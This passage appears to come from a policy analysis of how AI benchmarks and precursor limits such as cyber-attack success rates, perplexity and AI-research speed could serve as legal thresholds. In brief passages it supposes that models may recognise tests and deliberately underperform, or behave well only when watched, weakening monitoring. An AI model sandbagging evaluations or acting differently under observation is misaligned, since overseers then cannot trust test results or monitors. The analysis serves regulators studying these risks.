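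For example, developers may run a test so many times that they learn how to pass it. The researchers give this failure a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, so the risk is 0.8. If the benchmark's owner restricts how often developers can run it, the likelihood falls by 70%, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the benchmark scores 0.56 points for the reduction.

McGregor and colleagues convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100 in five areas. Benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, which covers precautions against contamination and overuse. Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 scored 28 or less in this area, mostly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. AIR-Bench averaged 34 across the five areas but scored only 4 for longevity. The refusal rates in the prevalence calculation and the requests in *Beyond Benchmarks* both came from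 AIR-Bench, so some of the weaknesses described above may reflect that benchmark more than benchmarks in general.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark that shares an author with BenchRisk, had the best average score, 74. An official should want independent confirmation of that score, though the shared author does not make it wrong. Scoring also depends on judgement, and when five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark owners report their own precautions without evidence, which would not be enough if a legal threshold depended on the score.

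BenchRisk can help a regulator reject a badly maintained test. But it mostly scores how people design, run and explain a benchmark, and a benchmark could do well on all of these without its results predicting any harm. Only a comparison with outcomes, such as the biology trial, can test whether the results predict harm.

### Watching what happens after release

Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmark-based approval with rules based on risk. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, a human expert would have to supervise the system, and auditors would examine its real outputs. In lower-risk uses, such as summarising text, companies would have to warn users clearly.

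Audits of real outputs avoid many of the problems with tests. An auditor who checks a sample of a hospital's AI-assisted diagnoses sees the questions doctors ask and can compare the answers with what happened to the patients. For frequent harms that people can detect and correct, this seems better than a score from before release. Audits could also provide the missing evidence of predictive validity by showing whether models with better scores caused less harm.

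The proposal is much weaker against catastrophic misuse. If the person using a model wants to build a weapon, requiring a human in charge adds no protection. A general-purpose model also has no single use for officials to classify. Auditors might notice suspicious requests or small incidents, but the first clear proof of the danger could be an attack. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can audit the outputs.

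Some testing before release is hard to avoid for such harms, and the argument in *Beyond Benchmarks* does not rule out every use of it. The argument is strongest against treating a good score as proof that a system is safe, and weaker against using a worrying score to require more scrutiny, because passing a capability test is stronger evidence that a system has the capability than failing is evidence that it lacks it.

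According to Eriksson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role both in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust and in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. In the first case, a misleading score could let an unsafe product onto the market. In the second, a harmless model whose score is too high would face extra duties, while a dangerous model whose score is too low would avoid them. A regulator can reduce the risk of missing dangerous models by treating a high score as enough to impose the extra duties, but not treating a low score alone as enough for exemption.

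## Placing the trigger: trials, test budgets and warning time

If a high score is enough to impose extra duties, someone has to decide what counts as high. A model's result on the 32-step simulated attack is a fraction, such as two completions in ten attempts, but a legal duty either applies or doesn't. The trigger therefore has to set the fraction at which the duties apply, and it has to be reached early enough for people to respond.

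### What failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts. Its true success rate could still be well above zero, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Statisticians therefore look for the highest rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time. If the rate is p and the n attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

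p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

The EPA's figure of 31% for ten healthy animals is higher because it allows a 2.5% chance instead of 5%.

Ruling out a 5% success rate is affordable. Testers have allowed up to 100 million *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at the simulated attack. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* gives a launch price of $2 per million input tokens for Google's newest model. At that price, an attempt using all 100 million tokens would cost about $200, and 59 attempts would cost about $12,000. Three million attempts would cost $600 million. These figures are rough because output tokens cost five times as much and repeated input costs much less.

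Even with unlimited money, direct testing could not establish a one-in-a-million rate. Three million attempts on one network show little about other networks, because the same obstacle may have stopped the model every time. Rare disasters also tend to arise from unusual combinations of circumstances, which testers are unlikely to have included in their tests.

Analysts can try to avoid the problem by testing stages separately. If an attack needs three breakthroughs and a model fails all 300 attempts at each, its success rate at each stage is probably below 1%. Multiplying the three bounds gives one in a million for the whole attack after only 900 attempts. But multiplying is valid only if the stages are independent. If a single weakness would let the model through all three, the true rate for the whole attack could be close to 1%.

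### One success in ten

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber triggers for increasingly dangerous abilities. The lowest fires when the rate at which a model completes the whole 32-step attack is "distinguishable from zero", with 100 million tokens per attempt and a number of attempts fixed in advance. They did not want the verdict to depend on "a single noisy draw", so they require the lower end of a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard range of plausible values for a success rate, to exceed zero. If the true success rate were at that lower end, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time.

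Requiring the lower bound on the success rate to be above zero does not give the intended protection, because it is equivalent to requiring at least one success. A model with a true success rate of zero never succeeds, so a single success always rules out zero. After one success in ten trials, the lower bound is 0.25%, which is enough to fire the trigger. One success in a thousand trials would also fire it.

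To guard against one lucky run, the rule has to compare the lower bound with a rate above zero. If the bound must exceed 5%, two successes in ten trials are too few, because they give a lower bound of 2.5%. Three successes give a bound of 6.7%, which fires the trigger. The table shows how often each rule would fire for models with different true success rates.

| True success rate | At least one success in ten | At least three in ten |
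|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The stricter rule almost never fires for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, but in two tests out of three it misses a model that succeeds 20% of the time. More attempts reduce both errors. In 50 attempts, a model needs seven successes to push the lower bound above 5%, and a model with a 20% success rate would reach seven about 90% of the time.

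Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly because they would have had to defend any other number. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so they regard the first completion as a real change in what AI can do. This is a reasonable case for a sensitive alarm, since a lucky success still counts and criminals can also try more than once. But anyone who wants such an alarm can write "one success" into the rule and leave out the confidence interval.

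Under OpenAI's one-success rule, a model passes each of the company's 15 simulated networks if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass a network 56% of the time. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists 12 passes for GPT-5.3 Codex, 11 for the newer GPT-5.4 and 14 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4's lower count may be due to chance.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), take a middle course in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They give a model five attempts at each task and count the task as within its reach if it succeeds at least twice, to exclude lucky successes.

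### Three counts for GPT-5.5

Whether GPT-5.5 meets the trigger could depend on how many successes are required, because three different counts of its completions have been reported, all from AISI tests.

OpenAI's safety report, published with the model in April 2026, gives one completion in ten attempts. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI had announced two in ten. Later that month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the figure at three in ten. The web version of OpenAI's report still gave one in ten at the end of May. Anterola and colleagues use two in ten but cite OpenAI's report, which gives one in ten.

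| Completions in ten | 95% interval for the true rate | One success needed | Lower bound above 5% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65% | Fires | Fires |

The intervals overlap so much that the three counts could reflect the same underlying ability. Yet under the stricter rule, only the third count would have triggered extra duties for GPT-5.5.

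AISI explains that Claude Mythos Preview rose from three completions to six because Anthropic had supplied a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI gives no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's count, but it may have made more attempts, corrected the scoring or tested a different version. If the three counts came from separate sets of attempts, the total would be six in thirty, with a lower bound of 7.7%, and the stricter trigger would fire. If they are revisions of one set, only the latest count matters.

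A trigger therefore has to specify which attempts count and which version of the model testers use. Otherwise a developer could repeat the test until the result fell below the trigger. If the trigger is three successes in ten attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 38% chance of staying below it. If the developer could run three sets of ten and report only the lowest, the chance would be 76%.

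### The computing budget

A model's result also depends on how much computing power testers allow. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. A trigger that required reliable success on all six would have fired only without the limit.

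Anterola and colleagues treat the test budget as part of the trigger because a model that fails ten times with 10 million tokens might succeed with 100 million. They cite gains of up to 59% on the 32-step attack when testers moved from the smaller budget to the larger.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much difference larger budgets make on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On a software-engineering benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. To check whether a model had stopped improving, they estimated its growth at the largest budget:

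growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2).

This gives the number of percentage points a model would gain from ten times as much computing if it kept improving at the same rate. A result below one point counted as a plateau, meaning that the last doubling of the budget had added less than 0.3 points.

All ten models examined on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step attack, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score that was apparently the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview at a high one. Anterola and colleagues' statement that no plateau had appeared therefore now holds for most models but not all. A test that stops while the score is still rising gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

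Newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide much of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets. Results at small budgets help show what an ordinary criminal could do, while results at large budgets help show what a well-funded group could do. A regulator could choose the budget by estimating what the attackers it worries about can afford, and raise it as computing becomes cheaper.

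The trigger must also specify the tools and feedback a model receives. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per attempt and compared models that were told whether each answer was right with models that were not. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, answering again raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. It is less realistic for a laboratory procedure, where a failure may not show until weeks later.

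### The costs of false alarms and misses

How many successes to require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as the sales a developer loses by restricting a harmless model. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that action would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

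p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm costs $100 million and a miss costs $900 million, officials should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%.

They then need to turn a test result into a probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that officials think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before they test it. Dangerous models complete 20% of their attempts, and harmless ones complete 1%. The probability that the model is dangerous, given its completions in ten attempts, is then:

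| Completions | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 89% |

With a cut-off of 10%, one success justifies acting, even though the model is probably harmless. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off rises to 50% and officials should wait for a second success. A one-success trigger can therefore suit a mild response, such as extra monitoring, while a ban on release would need stronger evidence because a mistaken ban does more harm.

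The developer and the public would choose different cut-offs. A developer loses sales if it restricts a harmless model, but other people suffer most of the harm if it releases a dangerous one. If the developer in this example suffered only 5% of the harm from a miss, it would restrict the model only when the probability of danger exceeded 69%. This is a reason for a public authority to set the cut-off even when the developer runs the test.

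The rule is less useful for catastrophes. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, officials would have to act unless the probability of danger was below about one in a million. Ten failed attempts would still leave it at 1.3%. More failures would lower it, but not below the probability that the test was missing the danger, for instance because the model had recognised the test and deliberately done badly. Nobody can put that probability below one in a million, so officials would have to act whatever the test showed.

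### Warning time

How early an alert has to come depends on how fast the indicator grows and how long the safeguards take to build. If an indicator doubles every d months and the safeguards take L months, then

alert level = limit × 2^(−L/d).

If an indicator doubles every four months and safeguards take six months to put in place, the alert should be set at 2^(−1.5), or about 35%, of the limit. This margin only allows for progress during the delay, so a cautious regulator might also want one for gaps in knowledge, like the EPA's uncertainty factors.

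The calculation is sensitive to the doubling time, which is hard to estimate. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long an expert would need, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. For broader software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of about four months from METR's data.

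| Doubling time | Alert level for six months' warning |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% of the limit |
| 4.7 months | 41% |
| 4 months | 35% |

A regulator who relied on the November estimate would have set the alert at 59%. If the indicator then doubled every four months, the regulator would have three months of warning instead of six.

The interval between tests also reduces warning time. If officials test every three months, a model could exceed the alert level the day after a test, so they need a nine-month margin to be sure of six months' warning. That would put the alert at 21% of the limit.

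Progress can also come in jumps. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing working attacks. If the indicator doubles every four months, seven months of progress multiplies it by 3.4. If one model scored just below an alert set at 35% of the limit, the next could score 19% above the limit with no earlier alert.

The formula also requires an indicator that can keep growing. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, and it may stay at zero until shortly before the danger arrives. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the 32-step attack in none of its ten attempts, and two months later Mythos Preview completed it in three. The average number of steps completed would have given earlier warning. It was 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 16 for Opus 4.6. An alert set at 11 steps would have fired more than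 four months before the first full completion, if someone had run the test when Opus 4.5 appeared.

Task length has no such ceiling in principle, but AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models solve nearly all of its long tasks. So these tasks could not show how close a model was to a 40-hour limit.

### Google's early warnings

When it announced its first safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one of the framework's main thresholds, which it calls *critical capability levels*. It aimed to test at every sixfold increase in computing and after every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind added a specific "alert threshold" for these tests.

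The cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro came the following month. According to Tech Policy Press, Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within "the next few months" and sped up its work on safeguards. So the company acted on the alert before it believed the danger had arrived.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appeared in early 2026, also passed the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published documents. By Google's own assessment, its models had still not reached the critical level about a year after the first alert. Progress may have been slower than Google expected, or Google may have set the alert threshold cautiously. But the critical level also changed in the meantime, so nobody can measure how much warning the first alert gave. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its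 definitions, and its cyber threshold now refers to expected harm instead of the cost of an attack.

In April 2026 Google added a lower set of thresholds in some areas, called *tracked capability levels*. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses the model against both sets for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the blog commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds", which is a weaker finding than that the model has reached them. After a small number of trials, testers will often be unable to confirm or rule out that a model has reached a threshold, so a trigger has to specify what happens in that case.

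OpenAI's two cyber levels can serve the same purpose, with High as a warning that Critical may be near. When OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, it cited the model's failure to produce a complete working attack on real, well-defended software as evidence that the model had not reached Critical. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical little more than four months later, so a six-month safeguards programme that began with GPT-5.5's release would have finished almost two months too late.

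## Limits on precursors when the outcome cannot be modelled

OpenAI's High and Critical levels concern cyberattacks, which criminals have carried out for decades. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, has no such history. Anterola and colleagues conclude that, for this reason, nobody can currently model how it would lead to harm. A regulator who still wants a limit can set it on a measurable precursor.

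### The legal argument and the nuclear comparison

If a treaty banned any AI system that could cause human extinction, only the extinction itself would conclusively prove a breach. Until then, a prosecutor would have to rely on a forecast, and the developer's experts would present a different one. Society survives when courts misjudge ordinary crimes, but it might not survive a mistake here. The legal argument for precursor limits is that the law should instead name conditions officials can check in advance, and penalise companies that meet them whether or not anyone has been hurt. European regulators can already fine a company for poor security of personal data even if nobody has stolen any.

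The argument is strongest against laws that apply only after a catastrophe. A law can also apply before any damage by referring to a predicted outcome, as SB 53 does with "foreseeable and material risk". But officials then have to justify the prediction, which could be hard when the law uses a word like "imminent", as Anthropic's draft federal bill does.

Nuclear agreements are the usual model for precursor limits. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which they can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the plutonium figure is close to what a weapon needs, with some allowance for waste. Inspectors can apply these figures without predicting whether a government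 will go to war.

The significant quantity of 8 kilograms mainly determines how small a diversion of plutonium inspectors should be able to detect. It is not a legal maximum, and several countries without nuclear weapons have held far more plutonium than that under inspection. Those countries are bound by treaty not to build weapons. The nuclear system therefore combines a ban on the outcome with careful measurement of a precursor.

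The comparison with AI is weaker still on the science. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium, enriched uranium or a similar material. Physicists know how much a bomb needs, and better software doesn't reduce that amount much. No AI measurement has a known value below which a catastrophe is impossible. A model just below a limit may be as dangerous as one just above it, and better tools or further training can make the same model more dangerous without changing the quantity the law measures. Model weights are also easier to copy than plutonium, and a thief can copy them in hours.

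Some proposed precursor limits apply to what an AI system can do, such as copy itself without help, acquire money and computers on a large scale, or systematically deceive people. These abilities are closer to harm than the number of operations used in training, but each still needs a test and a cut-off. A precise cut-off would also let companies see how far they could go without breaking the law.

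### A speed limit for AI progress

A regulator could limit how fast models improve instead of what they can do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all set thresholds of this kind for automated AI research, and Anterola and colleagues looked for a single threshold that would fit all three.

| Threshold | Speed of progress | Duration | Does AI have to be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the rate without significant help from AI | A year | It must plausibly be a substantial cause |
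| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 rate | "Several months" | Yes |
| Google | "Substantially" above historical rates | Not stated | Yes |
| Anterola and colleagues | Five times the trend | At least three months | Assumed but not tested |

Their rule has three steps:

1. Measure progress with a score that is available for several years of models. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and can add harder ones as old ones saturate.
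2. Fit a trend line to a company's scores over a fixed period, such as 2024. A period that moved forward each year would absorb any acceleration into the baseline.
3. Divide the latest model's gain by the time since an earlier model at least three months older, and compare the result with the trend. The model crosses the threshold if progress was at least five times as fast.

For Claude Mythos Preview they used scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it appeared 134 days earlier:

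(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

The researchers based the baseline on the 16-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. Anthropic's progress had therefore been about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of five times. Using Claude Opus 4.6, which was 61 days older than Mythos Preview, would give a ratio of 3.3. These ratios are approximate because the researchers extracted the scores from Anthropic's report and the baseline uses only two models.

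To show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are compatible, Anterola and colleagues compare the extra progress each would allow:

extra progress = (speed relative to trend − 1) × time.

Doubling the speed of progress for a year gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress, and five times the speed for three months gives the same amount, (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. But the two thresholds agree only for these combinations of speed and duration. A company that progressed four times as fast as the trend for a year would gain 36 extra months without ever crossing the proposed threshold. At the pace measured for Mythos Preview, a company would gain the 12 extra months that Anthropic's definition implies in about seven months, and it would not cross the proposed threshold then or later. A limit on total extra progress would fix this.

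Mythos Preview's pace was more than double the trend, but Anthropic's threshold also requires the doubling to be plausibly due to automation, so the pace alone does not show that the model met it. The company excludes acceleration from more staff or computing power. This exclusion makes the threshold better matched to the worry about AI improving itself, but harder for an outsider to check. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for a simultaneous jump in computing power, which would point to another cause. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, since it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk.

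A company could also avoid the threshold by delaying a model's release. In an invented example, a gain of 21 points in 91 days would be 5.1 times the trend, but holding the model back for another 15 days would lower the figure to 4.4. The researchers would prefer to count from the date when a model becomes available inside the company, which may require outside auditors. Even then, the rule would measure only how quickly people and earlier models produced the new model, before the new model has started helping with its successor.

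None of these thresholds is defined in terms of a harm. Anthropic's definition refers to the possibility of "even greater acceleration", which is more of the same precursor. Anterola and colleagues describe more of what might follow, including defences that fall behind attackers and models that nobody understands well enough to control. But they give no probability or death toll for these outcomes, so the figure of five times the trend is an interpretation of what companies have already accepted, not an estimate of when progress becomes dangerous.

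### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026, according to Anews, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different precursor. In an essay published by OpenAI, he asks developers to agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the whole text:

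log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token).

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. The table's second and third columns are calculated from the published log-perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

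| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | The model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Next expected window |

The differences look small, but Pachocki associates them with large changes in what models could do. GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at values below 0.8. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before the 0.76 model started producing what he calls groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar jump could occur in research on training AI models as soon as 2027.

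He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers might not be testing for them. He uses a general measure mainly for this reason, since a test for a particular ability can detect only dangers that someone has already thought of. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

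Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Companies use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about.
- It misses progress made after *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved models' abilities without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, because some text is unpredictable. Near that floor, small gains in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

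Because the lowest possible error is unknown, it is hard to judge how large an improvement is. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30.

The blog commentator thezvi supports publishing perplexity but thinks it is a serious gap that the measure neglects later training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress between the two models. It would also give a company near the limit a reason to move spending from pretraining to later stages. thezvi also questions whether lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, because many other things were improving at the same time.

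The other technical objection concerns *tokenisers*, the programs that split text into tokens. A model whose tokeniser uses longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.00. Both have a total error of 200, so they predict the file equally well. Yet their log-perplexities differ by almost as much as those of GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving mathematics problems.

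Microsoft has suggested dividing the total error by the number of bytes, which would give both models the same score of about 0.29 bits per byte. It also reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two log-perplexities are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had access to OpenAI's test text, but most companies lack that access.

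The test text is OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki acknowledges that how well older models such as GPT-2 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of their training data. A regulator would need a text that no company had trained on and that did not favour one company's programming style.

A legal limit would also give developers a reason to make their models score worse. A developer could alter its model to spread probability more evenly over the possible tokens while keeping them in the same order, so the most likely token would stay the same. If this lowered the typical probability of the correct token from 50% to 45%, log-perplexity would rise from 0.69 to 0.80. An auditor could detect and reverse such a change with access to the weights, but not from the published score alone.

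A limit on perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Commenting on OpenAI's figures, a METR employee wrote in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not account for that progress, but a limit on perplexity would if the progress improved pretraining.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

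On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made Pachocki's suggestion company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other tests.

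The condition for passing the first threshold would concern *monitorability*, how well people can tell what a model is doing. Developers now rely heavily on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI finds that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to reading the model's reasoning.

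This proposal requires measuring both the model and the safeguards, and OpenAI has not given a number for either. Measuring the safeguards may be harder. A regulator could ask what share of deliberately planted misbehaviour a monitoring system catches. But Pachocki expects models near the next window to become better at recognising tests, so the safeguard could appear to work best on models that have learned to behave well when tested.

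OpenAI argues that common limits would allow cautious companies to slow down without losing customers to their rivals. It cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. This is a good reason for a shared limit, but it does not show where to set it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and added that "the details will matter a lot", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

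### Amodei's proposed law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposal on the same day. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier of AI".

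Amodei has proposed what would be a precursor limit. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the government could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. Anthropic's June framework used a compute threshold to decide which developers to regulate, but The Decoder reported that the company wanted to move to capability thresholds later because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

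The proposed speed limit is easier to measure. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), starts when training ends. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

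The waiting period is easy to verify, but the law would still have to define "much more capable". The wait also permits rapid progress. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow four generations of models a year to help build their successors, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Anthropic's three leading models between November 2025 and April 2026 appeared 73 and 61 days apart, so a 60-day wait might not slow a company much below its recent pace.

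Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, made a similar criticism, saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating" (Common Dreams, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Under a permanent ban, officials would not have to judge safeguards, but they would still need a test of whether a system surpasses human abilities, preferably one that works before the system exists.

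Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong safety laws. He wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill, its October draft, which did none of what the essay describes. The draft would let the government block a model only over an imminent catastrophe, while the essay's proposal would let it act when safety had failed to keep up with capability. Bullock wants someone to write the stronger bill so that Anthropic has to support or oppose it publicly.

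Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn that an official approval process could give companies a stamp of approval for continuing dangerous work. This objection applies less to a decision to make a company stop, because an official can apply a precursor limit without judging the danger. It applies fully to a decision to let a company continue. Under both November proposals, a company may go past the limit once its safeguards are good enough, and officials can't judge that without knowing what the safeguards must prevent. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, raises a more practical worry, that companies already test their models and it is unclear how a law would give the tests or audits any force.

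### Justifying the number

Nuclear reactor safety goals also include precursor limits, but regulators can link core damage to a number of deaths. If an operator complains that a limit of one core damage event in 10,000 years is too strict, officials can estimate how many more deaths a looser limit would cause. No such calculation exists for a log-perplexity of 0.70 or for progress at five times the trend. If a developer complains that the 0.70 limit would delay a useful medicine, it can describe the loss, but the regulator can only say that models beyond that point may have abilities nobody has predicted.

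Experience would not settle the question either. Murray and colleagues' estimates of cyber losses can be checked against the money companies keep losing to criminals. But if developers stopped at 0.70 and no catastrophe followed, no one would know whether the limit had prevented one or been unnecessary. A disaster caused by a model at 0.75 would show that the limit was too loose, but precursor limits are meant to prevent such disasters.

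An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as the four-fifths rule for hiring has been. That rule's ratio measures the inequality it is meant to reduce, so a stricter cut-off requires less inequality. With perplexity, however, nobody knows whether a limit of 0.72 would be much safer than 0.70 or no safer at all.

The evidence needed to justify a precursor limit depends on what happens when a model reaches it. A duty to stop for 60 days and let outsiders examine the model needs only a plausible reason for concern, because a mistaken stop would end after 60 days. A permanent ban at the same limit would need evidence about harm, which a precursor limit does not supply.

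## From benchmark to legal threshold

A benchmark cannot by itself impose a legal duty, even one as limited as a 60-day stop. If regulators trust the 32-step simulated attack as a measure of cyber danger, and a new model completes it in four attempts out of ten, the developer can still carry on as before until a law sets the maximum number of completions. Developers and the public then have to accept that whoever set the limit had the right to do so. Someone other than the developer must be able to check the result, and the penalty for ignoring the limit must be large enough to deter developers.

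### Arguments about risk thresholds

The most direct way to set an acceptable level is to state how probable and how severe a harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed how regulators do this in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and they give five arguments for doing it in AI:

- A risk threshold limits harm to society directly, so regulators are less likely to restrict a harmless ability by mistake.
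- Regulators can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so direct safety work to where it prevents the most harm.
- A company has to act on its risk estimate and cannot simply file it away.
- A company that states its limit before it sees the estimate can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- Companies stay free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because the limit doesn't prescribe any.

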